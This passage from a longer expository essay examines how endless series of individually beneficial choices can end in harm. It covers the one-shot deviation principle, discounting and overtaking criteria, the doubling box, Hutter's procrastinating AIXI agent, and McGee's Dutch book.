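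Finite versions of the drinker's problem are a misleading guide to the endless one because the utility function is discontinuous at infinity. If it were continuous there, any limit of the best plans for longer and longer finite versions would be a best plan for the endless problem, because stopping at step T and fixing the later choices can lower utility by at most d_T. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games*, a reprint of the 1983 paper, establish a related result for games with several players, obtaining the equilibria of endless games as limits of approximate equilibria of finite games as the horizon grows and the approximation becomes exact.

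### When is checking single steps enough?

An endless problem has infinitely many histories, so comparing whole histories to find the best plan can be hopeless. It is much easier to check whether the agent could improve a plan by changing it at one step and following it everywhere else. The one-shot deviation principle is the rule that a plan is optimal if no such change, from any point reached, improves it.

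For this purpose, a plan has to state what the agent would do after every possible record of past choices, including records the plan would not produce. Suppose an agent chooses between C and D twice and gets 1 if she chooses C both times and 0 otherwise. She plans to choose D each time, whatever happens. Changing only her first choice gains nothing, and neither does changing her second choice after she has chosen D. But checking the record in which she chose C first reveals the flaw in her plan, because choosing C again would then gain her 1.

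In an endless problem, the principle depends on lower semicontinuity. The proof first shows that a plan is optimal if no finite deviation improves it. Suppose no finite deviation improves plan p, but some plan q is better. Let q_n be the plan of following q for the first n steps and p from then on. As n grows, the history q_n produces approaches the history q produces. If every q_n were worth no more than p, utility would have to jump up in the limit, which lower semicontinuity forbids. So for some n, q_n is better than p. But q_n differs from p in at most the first n steps, so it is a finite deviation that improves p, which contradicts the assumption.

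If a deviation at finitely many steps improves the plan, then so does a change at some single step, judged from that step onward. Among the improving deviations, at least one has the fewest changes. If the agent gains from the last change in that deviation when she reaches it, then that change is the single-step improvement. If she gains nothing from it, she can drop it and still improve the plan, so the deviation did not have the fewest changes, which is a contradiction. Capucci and colleagues prove the principle in this way for games whose payoffs are continuous at infinity. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove it from lower semicontinuity alone.

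The principle is older than the game-theoretic condition. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger cite David Blackwell's 1965 work for the version in dynamic programming, the mathematical theory of decisions made in stages. They also report that Matthew Sobel assumed a form of upper semicontinuity in 1975, and that Charles Blair showed in 1984 that the principle requires lower semicontinuity when there is a single agent.

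In games, a good plan corresponds to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best from every point in the game, given the others' strategies. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole use continuity at infinity in their 1991 textbook to prove the one-shot principle for these equilibria. He and Sun (2020) credit Fudenberg and Levine with showing that endless games with finitely many actions have a subgame-perfect equilibrium if payoffs are continuous at infinity.

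The principle can fail in a simple case. An agent chooses C or D at every step forever. She gets 1 if she always chooses C, and 0 if she ever chooses D. Suppose she plans always to choose D. Choosing C once, or a million times, still gives her 0 if she then goes back to D, so no finite deviation improves her plan, even though always choosing C would give her 1. Utility never drops in the limit, so a best plan exists, but she cannot find it by checking finite changes. Choosing C for the first n steps and D afterwards gives her 0 for every n, and utility rises to 1 only if she never stops choosing C.

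Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger have a two-player example that is closer to the reverse of the drinker's case. The players take turns either stopping the game or letting it continue. If player 1 stops it at an odd-numbered step w, both get −1/w. If player 2 stops it at an even-numbered step w, both get 1/w. If neither ever stops it, both get 1. Suppose player 1 always continues and player 2 always stops. Player 2 gets 1/2 by stopping at step 2. Waiting until step 4 would give her only 1/4, and waiting until step 6 only 1/6. Each delay lowers her payoff, but delaying forever would give her 1, so every step is harmful to her although the whole path is beneficial.

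The agent who always chooses D misses a gain, but she loses nothing she already had, and no series of improvements led her to 0. The drinker improves her utility at each step and ends with −1. Yet her plan to drink every day, whatever has happened so far, also passes the test of single steps, because skipping finitely many days never helps her. Abstaining for n days and then drinking daily is worth 1/2^n − 2, which approaches −2 as n grows, although never drinking is worth 0. The drop in her utility when she drinks forever explains how good steps lead her into harm, and the rise from near −2 to 0 when she never drinks explains why no finite set of changes gets her out.

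| Utility function | Drops in the limit? | Rises in the limit? | Best plan | A plan that passes the single-step test but is not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking without the penalty | No | No | Drink every day | None |
| Drinking with the penalty | Yes | Yes | None | Drink every day |
| EverBetter Wine | Yes | No | None | None |
| 1 for always choosing C, otherwise 0 | No | Yes | Always choose C | Always choose D |

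Unlike the drinker's plan, the plan never to drink the wine fails the single-step test, because drinking it today improves on that plan.

### Keeping value within reach and collecting it

An agent can have an excellent result available at every step and never obtain it. Suppose she gets 1 − 1/(n+1) if she stops at step n, so stopping at step 9 is worth 0.9 and stopping at step 99 is worth 0.99. However long she has waited, she can still get as close to 1 as she likes by stopping late enough. The attainable value therefore stays at 1 at every step, even if she never stops and gets 0.

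Dynamic programming has terms for the condition that holds here and the one that fails. They belong to work from the 1960s by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage on gambling and by Blackwell and Ralph Strauch on decisions in stages. Let V_t be the attainable value after the first t steps of a plan. Each choice can only remove possibilities, so V_0 ≥ V_1 ≥ V_2 ≥ …, and every V_t is at least u(h), the utility the plan yields. A plan is conserving if V_t never falls below V_0. It is equalizing if V_t approaches u(h), so that in the long run the agent gets whatever value she has kept attainable.

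A plan h is best exactly when V_t always equals V_0 and also approaches u(h). If both hold, then u(h) = V_0, and no plan is worth more than V_0. Conversely, if u(h) = V_0, every V_t equals them both because it lies between them.

Waiting forever is conserving, because the attainable value V_t stays at 1, but it is not equalizing, because the agent gets 0. Stopping at step n is equalizing, because the attainable value after she stops is what she gets. It is not conserving, because stopping gives up 1/(n+1). No plan has both properties, so no plan is best.

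The drinker's plans divide in the same way. If she drinks every day, V_t stays at 1, but her utility is −1. If she skips day t, she lowers the attainable value by 1/2^t, so any plan that avoids the penalty fails to conserve. An agent who never gives up any attainable value will therefore drink every day. Never giving up attainable value is a sensible policy in a finite problem, but it fails here because it never requires her to collect that value.

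Upper semicontinuity removes this difficulty because it makes every plan equalizing. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* uses an equivalent condition called upper-convergence, which requires possible gains in utility to shrink to zero as one moves along a history. Its counterpart, lower-convergence, requires possible losses to shrink to zero.

The paper also shows how an agent can hold a false estimate that looks correct at every step. Dynamic programming often computes a plan's value today from its value tomorrow. Suppose the drinker estimates that drinking every day is worth 0.9. If she has drunk every day so far, she can still get more than 0.9 by stopping late enough and less than 0.9 by never stopping, so 0.9 is within the possible range. If she makes the same estimate every day, each estimate agrees with the next, yet the plan is worth −1.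 Upper-convergence excludes overestimates of this kind, and lower-convergence excludes the corresponding underestimates.

The results are simpler if utility is a sum of rewards, one for each step, that all have the same sign. Strauch studied the case in which no reward is positive. The agent's total can then never rise, so V_t, the attainable value after t steps, is at most her total so far. Since her total approaches u(h), V_t does too, and every plan is equalizing. If an agent conserves value at every step, her plan is therefore optimal.

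However, she cannot rely on the single-step test. In an example from the same paper on dynamic programming, Bob loses 1 if he ever leaves and nothing if he stays forever. If he plans to leave at every opportunity, staying one more step does not help because he will leave at the next one, even though staying forever would avoid the loss.

Blackwell studied the case in which no reward is negative, and there the two results are reversed. The agent never loses what she has collected, so any plan that follows h for long enough secures nearly all of u(h). Utility therefore cannot rise suddenly in the limit, and a plan that passes the single-step test is best. However, conserving value no longer guarantees that a plan is best. For example, the problem whose payoff is 1 − 1/(n+1) has no negative rewards, since waiting earns 0. Waiting forever conserves the attainable value but collects none of it.

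The drinker's utility is not a sum of daily rewards of either kind, or of any kind in which each day's reward depends only on what she has done up to that day. If it were, she could start abstaining on any day and continue until her running total rose above −1/4, which would eventually happen because abstaining forever from that day gives her a utility of at least 0. She could then drink daily until the total fell below −3/4, which would also happen because drinking forever from then on gives her at most −1. If she repeated this forever, the total would never converge, but her utility function assigns that history a definite value. The penalty therefore cannot be spread over daily rewards in a way that reproduces her utility.

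### Conditions other than continuity

Whether the drinker's utility function is discontinuous depends on which histories count as close. Here, two histories are close if they agree for a long time. If no two different histories counted as close, every utility function would be continuous, because no sequence of different histories would converge. But the set of histories would then no longer be compact, and the guarantees above would no longer hold.

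Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger make this precise by allowing any notion of closeness that meets two requirements. The set of histories must be compact, and if every history in a sequence passes through the same point of the game, any history the sequence approaches must pass through it too. Their one-shot principle holds for every such notion. Drinking every day passes the single-step test without being best, so no such notion can make the drinker's utility lower semicontinuous. None can make it upper semicontinuous either, because an upper semicontinuous function on a compact set has a highest value, and her utility has none.

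Kowalczyk weakens the condition on preferences instead. His principle of transfinite transitivity extends ordinary transitivity to infinite sequences: if each option in a sequence is at least as good as the one before, and the sequence approaches x, then x is at least as good as the first option. The principle is weaker than continuity because it allows an agent to give one good absolute priority over another and to regard some options as incomparable. Following a 1974 result by T. Smith, Kowalczyk shows that if an agent can compare all her options and ranks them transitively, a strict version of the principle holds exactly when every infinite compact set of options has a best option.

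Requiring that the limit be no worse than the start is not enough to rule the harm out. Kowalczyk illustrates this with a clock face, adapted from work by Nikolai Kukushkin. Divide the face into a right half, from 12:00 up to but not including 6:00, and a left half, from 6:00 up to but not including 12:00. Within each half, later times are better, and times in different halves are incomparable. An agent who starts at 12:00 and moves through ever later times in the right half approaches 6:00, which is not worse than 12:00. From 6:00 she can improve again through the left half and approach 12:00. For any time on the clock there is a better one, so no time is a satisfactory choice, even though no single series of improvements ends in anything worse than its starting point.

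Kowalczyk also uses Satan's Apple to show that improving plans and their outcomes may not approach the same limit. If Eve's expulsion is abrupt, the outcomes in which she stays in Eden need not approach exile, even though her plans approach taking every piece. In that case he blames the lack of compactness and suggests that she faces a dilemma with no rational choice. If each piece shortens her stay, so that the outcomes do approach exile, he blames her preferences. The first diagnosis seems more natural for the drinker, since a life with a thousand drinks has none of the harm of an endless drinking life, but she has no best plan under either diagnosis.

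Another approach excludes endless histories. In *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, Abramsky and Winschel (2018) prove a one-shot principle without assuming continuity, but only for strategies that would end the game in finitely many steps from any point. They apply it to a dollar auction in which bids rise one cent at a time. In every equilibrium they find, one player always stops and the other always continues.

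Capucci and colleagues dispute the claim that this avoids the need for continuity. In their view, Abramsky and Winschel's notion of equilibrium is closer to requiring that no single change helps. The usual notion allows a player to change infinitely many choices, and continuity is needed to show that the two match. Bob's case supports them. His plan to leave at every opportunity meets Abramsky and Winschel's condition, because it always ends the game and no single change improves it. But the plan is worse than staying forever, if staying forever is a possible history and has its own utility.

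Continuity is also unnecessary for the one-shot principle if each player makes only finitely many decisions in any history, even when the game never ends. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove the principle for all such games, because every player then has a last decision. Suppose a different person decides whether to drink on each day, and they all share the drinker's utility function. Each makes only one choice and does better by drinking, whatever the others do. Drinking every day therefore passes the single-step test and is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. But they all end up with −1, when they could all have had 0 by abstaining.

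## What happens when daily utilities are added over endless time?

No series of daily rewards can reproduce the drinker's penalty, but an endless series of beneficial steps can still do harm when utility is just the sum of daily amounts. Suppose an agent who lives forever receives one unit of utility a day. On each day n, she may give up one unit to gain an extra unit on day 2n and another on day 2n + 1, so each trade gains her one unit overall. The trade on day 1 adds one unit to each of days 2 and 3, the trade on day 2 adds one unit to each of days 4 and 5, and so on.

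If she accepts only the first three trades, her days are worth 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, and 1 from then on, so she gains three units. If she accepts every trade, she gives up one unit every day and, from day 2 on, receives one extra unit a day, because every whole number above 1 equals 2n or 2n + 1 for exactly one n. Her days are worth 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, so she loses a unit on day 1 and gains nothing.

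Each trade is locally improving because it takes one unit from the plan and adds two, whatever other trades she accepts. As with the drinker, starting late makes things worse. If she refuses the first 99 trades and accepts all the rest, she gives up a unit on each of days 100 to 199, and the units she gains from day 200 onward only offset those she gives up from then on, so she loses 100 units instead of one.

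Unlike the drinker, she can take infinitely many steps without harm. If she trades only on days 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on, she receives the full gain from each trade before making the next, and her gains grow without limit. She ends up worse off only if she keeps giving up her gains as fast as they arrive.

### Four ways to judge the trades

The undiscounted total is the limit of the running total as the days go on. If an ordinary day counts as 1, the total is infinite whatever the agent does, and Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) note in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that two infinite totals cannot be compared. If an ordinary day counts as 0, the total measures her gain from trading. Making only the first N trades gives a total of N, and making all of them gives −1. Some plans have no total even on this scale. If she trades only on even-numbered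 days, for example, her running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever.

The overtaking criterion compares the running totals of two plans day by day, so it needs only finite sums. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, counts one plan as at least as good as another if, for any margin, however small, there is a day after which it never falls behind by more than that margin. A trade on day n puts the agent one unit behind until day 2n and one unit ahead from day 2n + 1 on, so it is an improvement. If she accepts every trade, she is one unit behind from the first day on, so accepting all is worse than refusing all. No plan is best by this criterion, because any plan that refuses a trade would be better with it.

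The long-run average is the limit of the running total divided by the number of days. A one-unit gain adds 1/T to the average over T days, and this approaches zero as T grows. The effect of a one-unit loss disappears in the same way. The average is therefore 1 whether she accepts none, a thousand or all of the trades.

The discounted sum multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each day of delay. Day 1 has weight 1, and day t has weight γ^(t−1). If γ = 0.9, the return on a unit given up on day n is worth 0.9^n + 0.9^(n+1) = 1.9 × 0.9^n in that day's terms. The agent gains from the trade only if this exceeds 1. It is about 1.01 on day 6 and 0.91 on day 7, so the agent should accept the first six trades and refuse the rest.

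| Trades accepted | Gain in undiscounted total | Overtaking, compared with refusing all | Change in long-run average | Gain in discounted sum (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | Better | 0 | 0.71 |
| First 6 | 6 | Better | 0 | 1.77 |
| First 20 | 20 | Better | 0 | 0.08 |
| First 21 | 21 | Better | 0 | −0.01 |
| First 50 | 50 | Better | 0 | −0.95 |
| All | −1 | Worse | 0 | −1 |

Jonsson calls the average "unselective" and overtaking "overselective", the latter because it sometimes leaves two plans unranked. In his example, one plan gives daily utilities of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other gives c on the first day and then follows the same sequence. If c is 1, the first plan is one unit ahead after odd-numbered days and one unit behind after even-numbered days, so neither overtakes the other. Average overtaking, a finer criterion, settles such cases by averaging one plan's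 lead over the other across time. It doesn't help with the trades, because the lead settles at +1 after any single trade and stays at −1 if she accepts them all.

### Why the criteria disagree

The undiscounted sums conflict because the agent can add the same costs and payments in two orders. Adding them trade by trade gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which grows without limit. Adding them day by day gives −1 + 0 + 0 + ..., which equals −1.

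Discounting makes the two orders agree as long as the weights of all the days have a finite sum. Call that sum W, and let w_1 be the weight of day 1. Accepting every trade loses a unit on every day, for a total of W, and gains a unit on every day except day 1, for a total of W − w_1. The net result is a loss of w_1. Gains cannot add up to a loss, so some of the trades must be losses. With γ = 0.9, the first six trades together are worth about 1.77 and all the later ones about −2.77.

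Without discounting, the conflict follows from three of the five conditions that Jonsson sets out for ranking streams of daily utilities:

- Monotonicity: a stream gets better if one day improves and no day gets worse.
- Equal treatment of dates: swapping the utilities of two days makes no difference.
- Invariance: adding the same stream to two others does not change which of them is better.

An extra unit on day 2n is as good as one on day n, by equal treatment. Moving a unit from day n to day 2n therefore leaves an agent no better or worse off, whatever the rest of her plan, by invariance. A trade does this and also adds a unit on day 2n + 1, so it is an improvement by monotonicity. But the net effect of accepting every trade is to lose one unit on day 1, which is worse than refusing them all, again by monotonicity. So any transitive ranking that meets the three conditions must rank each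 trade as an improvement and the whole series as a loss.

Avoiding the conflict requires giving up one of the conditions. The long-run average violates monotonicity, since improving day 1 does not raise the average, and discounting violates equal treatment.

### What discounting guarantees

Suppose every daily reward lies between 0 and R, and two histories agree for the first t days. They can differ by at most R on day t + 1, which has weight γ^t, by at most R on day t + 2, which has weight γ^(t+1), and so on. Their discounted sums therefore differ by at most

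γ^t R + γ^(t+1) R + γ^(t+2) R + ... = γ^t R/(1 − γ).

This bound shrinks to 0 as t grows, so the discounted sum is continuous at infinity, and an endless series of improvements cannot end in harm. In the trading example, each day is worth between 0 and 2 units, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 20 × 0.9^t. The agent's actions after day 50 can change the total by at most about 0.1 units, and her actions after day 100 by at most about 0.0005.

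With discounting, therefore, trading too much harms the agent after a finite number of trades. An agent with γ = 0.9 who accepts the first 21 trades is already slightly worse off than if she had refused them all, and each further trade brings her total closer to −1. Without discounting, her total rises with every trade, and only the plan to trade forever is bad.

The bound does not solve the drinker's problem. Her pleasures already form a discounted sum with γ = 1/2, and no discount factor can reduce her penalty because the penalty is not assigned to any date.

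A discount factor closer to 1 postpones the last worthwhile trade, from day 68 at γ = 0.99 to day 692 at γ = 0.999. In many problems, the best plan stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. A plan that is best for every γ above some threshold and below 1 is called "Blackwell optimal", after David Blackwell. Dewanto and Gallagher report that such a plan always exists in a finite Markov decision process, a problem with finitely many states and actions in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) uses this fact to find plans with the best long-run average utility by solving a discounted problem.

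The trades have no Blackwell-optimal plan. If the agent refuses the trade on day n, she would do better to accept it once γ is close enough to 1. If she accepts every trade, she loses a unit of day-1 utility at every γ. The theorem does not apply because the state must record every payment she is still owed, and the number of such payments can grow without limit.

### The doubling box

Discounting also needs a limit on the rewards. In *The Doubling Box*, a forum post, an immortal agent owns a sealed box containing one unit of utility. The contents double every day until she opens it, and she gets nothing if she never does. If she opens it after n days, the contents are worth 2^n, and their discounted value is 2^n × γ^n = (2γ)^n.

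With γ = 0.4 this is 0.8^n, which falls every day, so she should open the box at once. With γ = 0.6 it is 1.2^n, which rises every day, so waiting one more day is always better. Opening it after ten days is worth about 6.2 to her now, but if she always waits, she gets nothing. With γ = 0.5, every opening day is worth 1, and the only worse choice is never to open the box.

The discounting bound fails here because the box's contents have no upper limit R. A smaller discount factor does not solve the problem in general. An agent with γ = 0.4 is safe if the contents double, but if they triple, their discounted value is again 1.2^n. According to the post, the same problem arises with any discount function that never reaches zero, since the contents can always grow fast enough to outweigh it.

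A ceiling on utility combined with discounting gives her a reason to stop, though a ceiling alone does not, as with the choice of a lifespan. In a variant from the same post, the box holds 5 units on the first day, 7.5 on the second, 8.75 on the third and so on towards 10. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values on the first four days are 5, 6.75, 7.09 and 6.83, and they keep falling after that, so she should open the box on the third day.

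The post's author replies with another box, whose contents grow at ever shorter intervals until the box vanishes at a fixed time. An agent who can act arbitrarily fast again has no best moment to open it. Discounting by clock time no longer helps, because infinitely many steps fit into a short time and the weight hardly falls from one step to the next. The bound above doesn't apply here, since it assumes that the weight shrinks by a fixed factor at every step.

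### Hutter's postponing agent

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter encountered the problem of endless postponement while designing AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2000) calls the choice of horizon the model's only significant arbitrary element. Using an infinite horizon would remove that choice, but he found that doing so can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

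*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* discusses the case again under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for s consecutive days earns s² days of holiday. Each day of holiday is worth 1 and each day of work is worth 0. If the agent lives for m days, its best plan is to work for the first s days and rest for the remainder, where s + s² = m. An agent that lives for 110 days works for 10 and rests for 100, and one that lives for 10,100 days works for 100 and rests for 10,000. If it instead alternated two days of work with four days off, it would spend only about two thirds of its life on holiday.

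As the lifetime grows, the agent works longer before taking its holiday. In the limit, it never stops working to collect a reward, so its total reward is 0. After s days of work, one more day adds 2s + 1 days to the holiday it can take, but, as in Trumped, the extra day helps only if the agent later stops.

Hutter shows that an agent makes the same mistake even when it knows the rules of its environment. It fails because it copies the limit of the best finite plans. An immortal agent could succeed in the same environment by working for one day and resting for one, then working for two and resting for four, then working for three and resting for nine, and so on. After ten rounds it would have had 385 days off out of 440, and the proportion of days off approaches 1 as the rounds continue.

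The trades go wrong in the same way. An agent who lives for 101 days should accept the first 50 trades, for a total of 151 units. The best plan for a longer life includes more trades, and in the limit it includes all of them. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (Cai and Nitta, 2008) shows that no other plan overtakes the limit of the best finite plans if the loss from switching to the limit plan becomes negligible compared with the total as the horizon grows. The trades don't meet this condition. Accepting every trade over 101 days gives 100 units instead of 151, a loss of about a third, and the proportion stays near a third however long the life.

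In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter is unsure whether the horizon matters much as long as it is long enough, or whether it will prove a central problem for any AI system that plans. Discounting allows an endless life, but every discount introduces its own time scale. Hutter (2006) measures this time scale in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* by the effective horizon, the delay after which at most half of the total remaining weight is left. For a fixed γ, this is ln 2/ln(1/γ), or about 6.6 days if γ = 0.9 and 69 days if γ = 0.99.

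These numbers are close to the last worthwhile trades, on days 6 and 68. A trade on day n returns two units after about n days, so it is worth making as long as a reward delayed that long keeps a little more than half its weight. The effective horizon keeps the agent from trading endlessly, but it also keeps her from pursuing some distant gains. Hutter notes that every effective horizon is too short for some task; a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

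A short horizon does not protect an agent if the horizon moves forward with it. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that gives full weight to the next two steps and none to anything later. It can collect 1/2 now, 2/3 if it waits one step, 3/4 if it waits two, and so on. At first it plans to wait one step and collect 2/3. When the time comes, 3/4 is only one step away, so it waits again. It keeps changing its plan this way, as people with present bias sometimes do, and never collects anything. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 would wait two steps and take the 3/4.

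Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment only if the weights it uses later are proportional to those it started with. If weights depend only on the length of the delay, only a fixed discount factor meets this condition. But weights can also depend on the date. Hutter considers a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)) for day t, which makes the effective horizon on day k equal to k. The agent then looks further ahead as it ages, but still keeps to its plans. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports simulations in which a similar growing horizon affected when an agent collected distant rewards, while hyperbolic discounting, in which weights fall steeply at first and then more slowly, could make it procrastinate.

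An agent with Hutter's date-based weights would refuse every trade. A unit on day n has weight 1/(n(n + 1)), and the two units the agent would get in exchange have a combined weight of half that. On day 1, for example, the agent would give up 1/2 and get 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4. The agent avoids the loss from endless trading but also misses the gains from the first few trades.

### Is it wrong to discount the future?

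This remedy, discounting, has many critics because it treats a benefit as less valuable merely for coming later. Cai and Nitta collect some of their objections in *Treating the Future Equally*. Frank Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and attributed it to a weak imagination. Arthur Pigou compared it to a defect in our ability to see far away, and Roy Harrod called it a polite name for rapacity. Robert Solow held that society should act as if it gave no preference to the present.

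If the discount factor γ is 0.95 a year, harm in 200 years has about 1/28,500 of the weight of the same harm today. Solow complained that at discount rates like those in financial markets, even enormous damage two centuries away counts for almost nothing.

The charge of injustice is strongest when the rewards go to different people. Jonsson notes that a stream of rewards can represent either what one immortal consumer receives or the welfare of successive generations. A trading agent who cares less about day 1,000 than about day 1 neglects only herself if she receives all the rewards, but if each day belongs to a different generation, she favours some people over others because of when they live. The charge of arbitrariness applies in both cases, since nothing in the trades determines whether she should stop after day 6 or day 692.

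Defenders of discounting can answer that equal treatment also has problems. Cai and Nitta cite Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 argument that the real numbers cannot label every level of satisfaction over an infinite future if the agent is neutral about timing. Jonsson reports a related result that nobody can explicitly define a ranking that compares all endless streams of 0s and 1s and satisfies both monotonicity and equal treatment. An agent who treats all dates equally must therefore leave some plans unranked or rely on a ranking that she cannot state.

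This reply shows that discounting is convenient, which is a weak defence against a charge of injustice, and it doesn't apply to every problem. Cai and Nitta's second paper studies an economy in which output is capital raised to the power α, and each generation divides output between consumption and saving. The best plan saves a share α of output without discounting, or αγ with a discount factor γ. If α = 0.3, a planner with γ = 0.9 would save 27% instead of 30% and leave later generations poorer. The undiscounted problem has a good solution under the overtaking criterion, so the planner has no technical need to discount.

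A better reply is that the future may not arrive. If the agent has a constant chance 1 − γ of dying after each day, she is alive to collect the reward of day t with probability γ^(t−1). Her expected undiscounted total then equals the discounted sum, as Dewanto and Gallagher explain. Each day counts equally if she reaches it, and the lower weight only reflects the chance that she won't. The end comes from outside, unlike in random stopping, where the agent lets chance decide when to quit. The economist Nicholas Stern otherwise wants equal treatment for future generations, but he accepts discounting for this kind of uncertainty about existence. AIXI may have such a chance of death built in. The probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions an interpretation of the missing part as the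 chance that the agent dies.

The risk of termination justifies a discount only as large as that risk. With a yearly risk of one in a thousand, harm in 200 years keeps about 82% of its weight, far more than with γ = 0.95. The agent still stops trading eventually, as she would with any fixed γ below 1. But Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a fixed γ may be inaccurate if the chance of termination depends on the agent's state or actions. An agent whose choices can shorten her life has to count that danger as a consequence of each choice.

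The reply also fails if the danger declines fast enough. Suppose the agent always has a better than even chance of living forever. At each trade, she is more likely than not to live to receive each of the two units offered in return, so she expects to get back more than the unit she gives up. Every trade therefore raises her expected total utility, yet if she accepts them all, she loses a unit on day 1 and gains nothing. Uncertainty about survival is not enough to justify the discounting that would stop her.

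## What do chance and unbounded utility add?

Chance can produce a drop at infinity even when no endless history carries a penalty. Every bet in an endless series can have a positive expected value (the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities), yet an agent who accepts them all can be certain to lose. A single agent can face such a series only if her utility is unbounded, whereas the drinker's utility stays between −2 and 1.

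### McGee's bets

The philosopher Vann McGee published such a series in 1999 as an "airtight Dutch book". A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts all of them. In the version by Arntzenius and colleagues, a stranger named Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. He offers Bill Gates, who values every dollar equally, an endless list of bets on when that will happen.

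| Bet | Gates loses | Gates wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if it first comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it first comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if it first comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

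A bet is void in all other cases. Each possible loss is $2 more than twice the one before, and each possible win is $3 more than twice the one before. On bet 2, Gates loses $4 with probability 1/2 and wins $9 with probability 1/4, so its expected value is −2 + 2.25 = 0.25 dollars. From bet 2 on, bet n has an expected value of 1/2^n dollars, and the expected values of all the bets add up to $2.

Gates takes every bet. If tails comes on toss 1, he wins $3 on bet 1 and loses $4 on bet 2. If it comes on toss 2, he wins $9 on bet 2 and loses $10 on bet 3. Whichever toss it comes on, he loses one dollar more on the next bet than he wins on the current one, so Ivan asks for his dollar without tossing the coin.

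Suppose he takes only the first ten bets. He then loses $1 with probability 511/512, wins $3,069 with probability 1/1,024, and otherwise breaks even. The rare win is large enough to give the ten bets an expected value of almost $2. In general, the first n bets have an expected value of 2 − 1/2^n dollars, which rises with every bet, but the complete list has an expected value of −$1.

As with the endless trades, the two answers come from adding the same amounts in two orders. Let p_k be the probability that tails first comes on toss k, and let x(n, k) be what bet n pays in that case. Adding bet by bet means working out the expected value of each bet and then summing over the bets:

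Σ_n Σ_k p_k x(n, k) = 1.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 2.

Adding toss by toss means working out the net result for each toss and then averaging:

Σ_k p_k Σ_n x(n, k) = −1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 − ... = −1.

The order makes no difference if the total stays finite when every loss counts as a positive amount. Here that total is infinite. Bet 4 combines an expected loss of $2.75 with an expected gain of about $2.81, and both figures approach $3 in later bets. Only the second sum describes what happens to Gates.

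As with the drinker, refusing a single bet doesn't help. If Gates takes every bet except the first, his expected result falls from −$1 to −$2.50. But his problem is more complicated than hers, because some sets of bets have no expected value. For the odd-numbered bets, the sum 1.5 − 2.5 + 2.625 − 2.875 + ... does not converge. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that such sets cannot, in general, be compared with others.

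### Staking everything

A simpler game has the same drop. An agent starts with one unit of money and values money in proportion to its amount. She may stake everything she has on a 51% chance of doubling it, as many times as she likes. Each round multiplies her expected wealth by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02.

| Rounds she plans to play | Wealth if she wins them all | Chance of that | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
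| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 in 700,000 | 1.49 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 6 in 10^30 | 7.24 |
| No end | – | 0 | 0 |

After n rounds her expected wealth is 1.02^n, which grows without limit, and her chance of having avoided ruin is 0.51^n, which shrinks to zero. If she never stops, she is ruined with probability 1, on average after about two rounds.

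As with an offer in Rouble Trouble, one more round is worth playing if she will play only finitely many others, and makes no difference if she will play infinitely many. Unlike Rouble Trouble, this game does not require a supertask, because she is ruined on a definite day.

An agent whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would never stake everything, because having nothing would be infinitely bad for her. That protects her from this game. But her utility has no upper bound, so someone who offered large enough prizes, and left her a little money whenever she lost, could lead her through a similar series of bets.

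### Very long chains of good trades

Even a finite series of good gambles can look foolish if it is long enough. *Lifespan Dilemma* (steven0461 and Yudkowsky) presents a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, built from an argument by Wei Dai. A person has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within the hour. A tempter offers to replace that lifespan with 10^(10^(10^10)) years if she accepts a 79.99992% chance of getting it. The trade lowers her chance of survival by one part in a million, and he keeps offering similar trades. After about 2.3 billion of them, her chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10^1000.

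In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then to trade that for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below 1 in 10^21, and she dies that night.

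Each trade multiplies her expected number of years by 9.99. If she values years in proportion to their number, the proof that a finite chain of improvements cannot end in harm applies to her, and the last ticket is better than the first by her own ranking. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has to reject the ranking or at least one of the trades.

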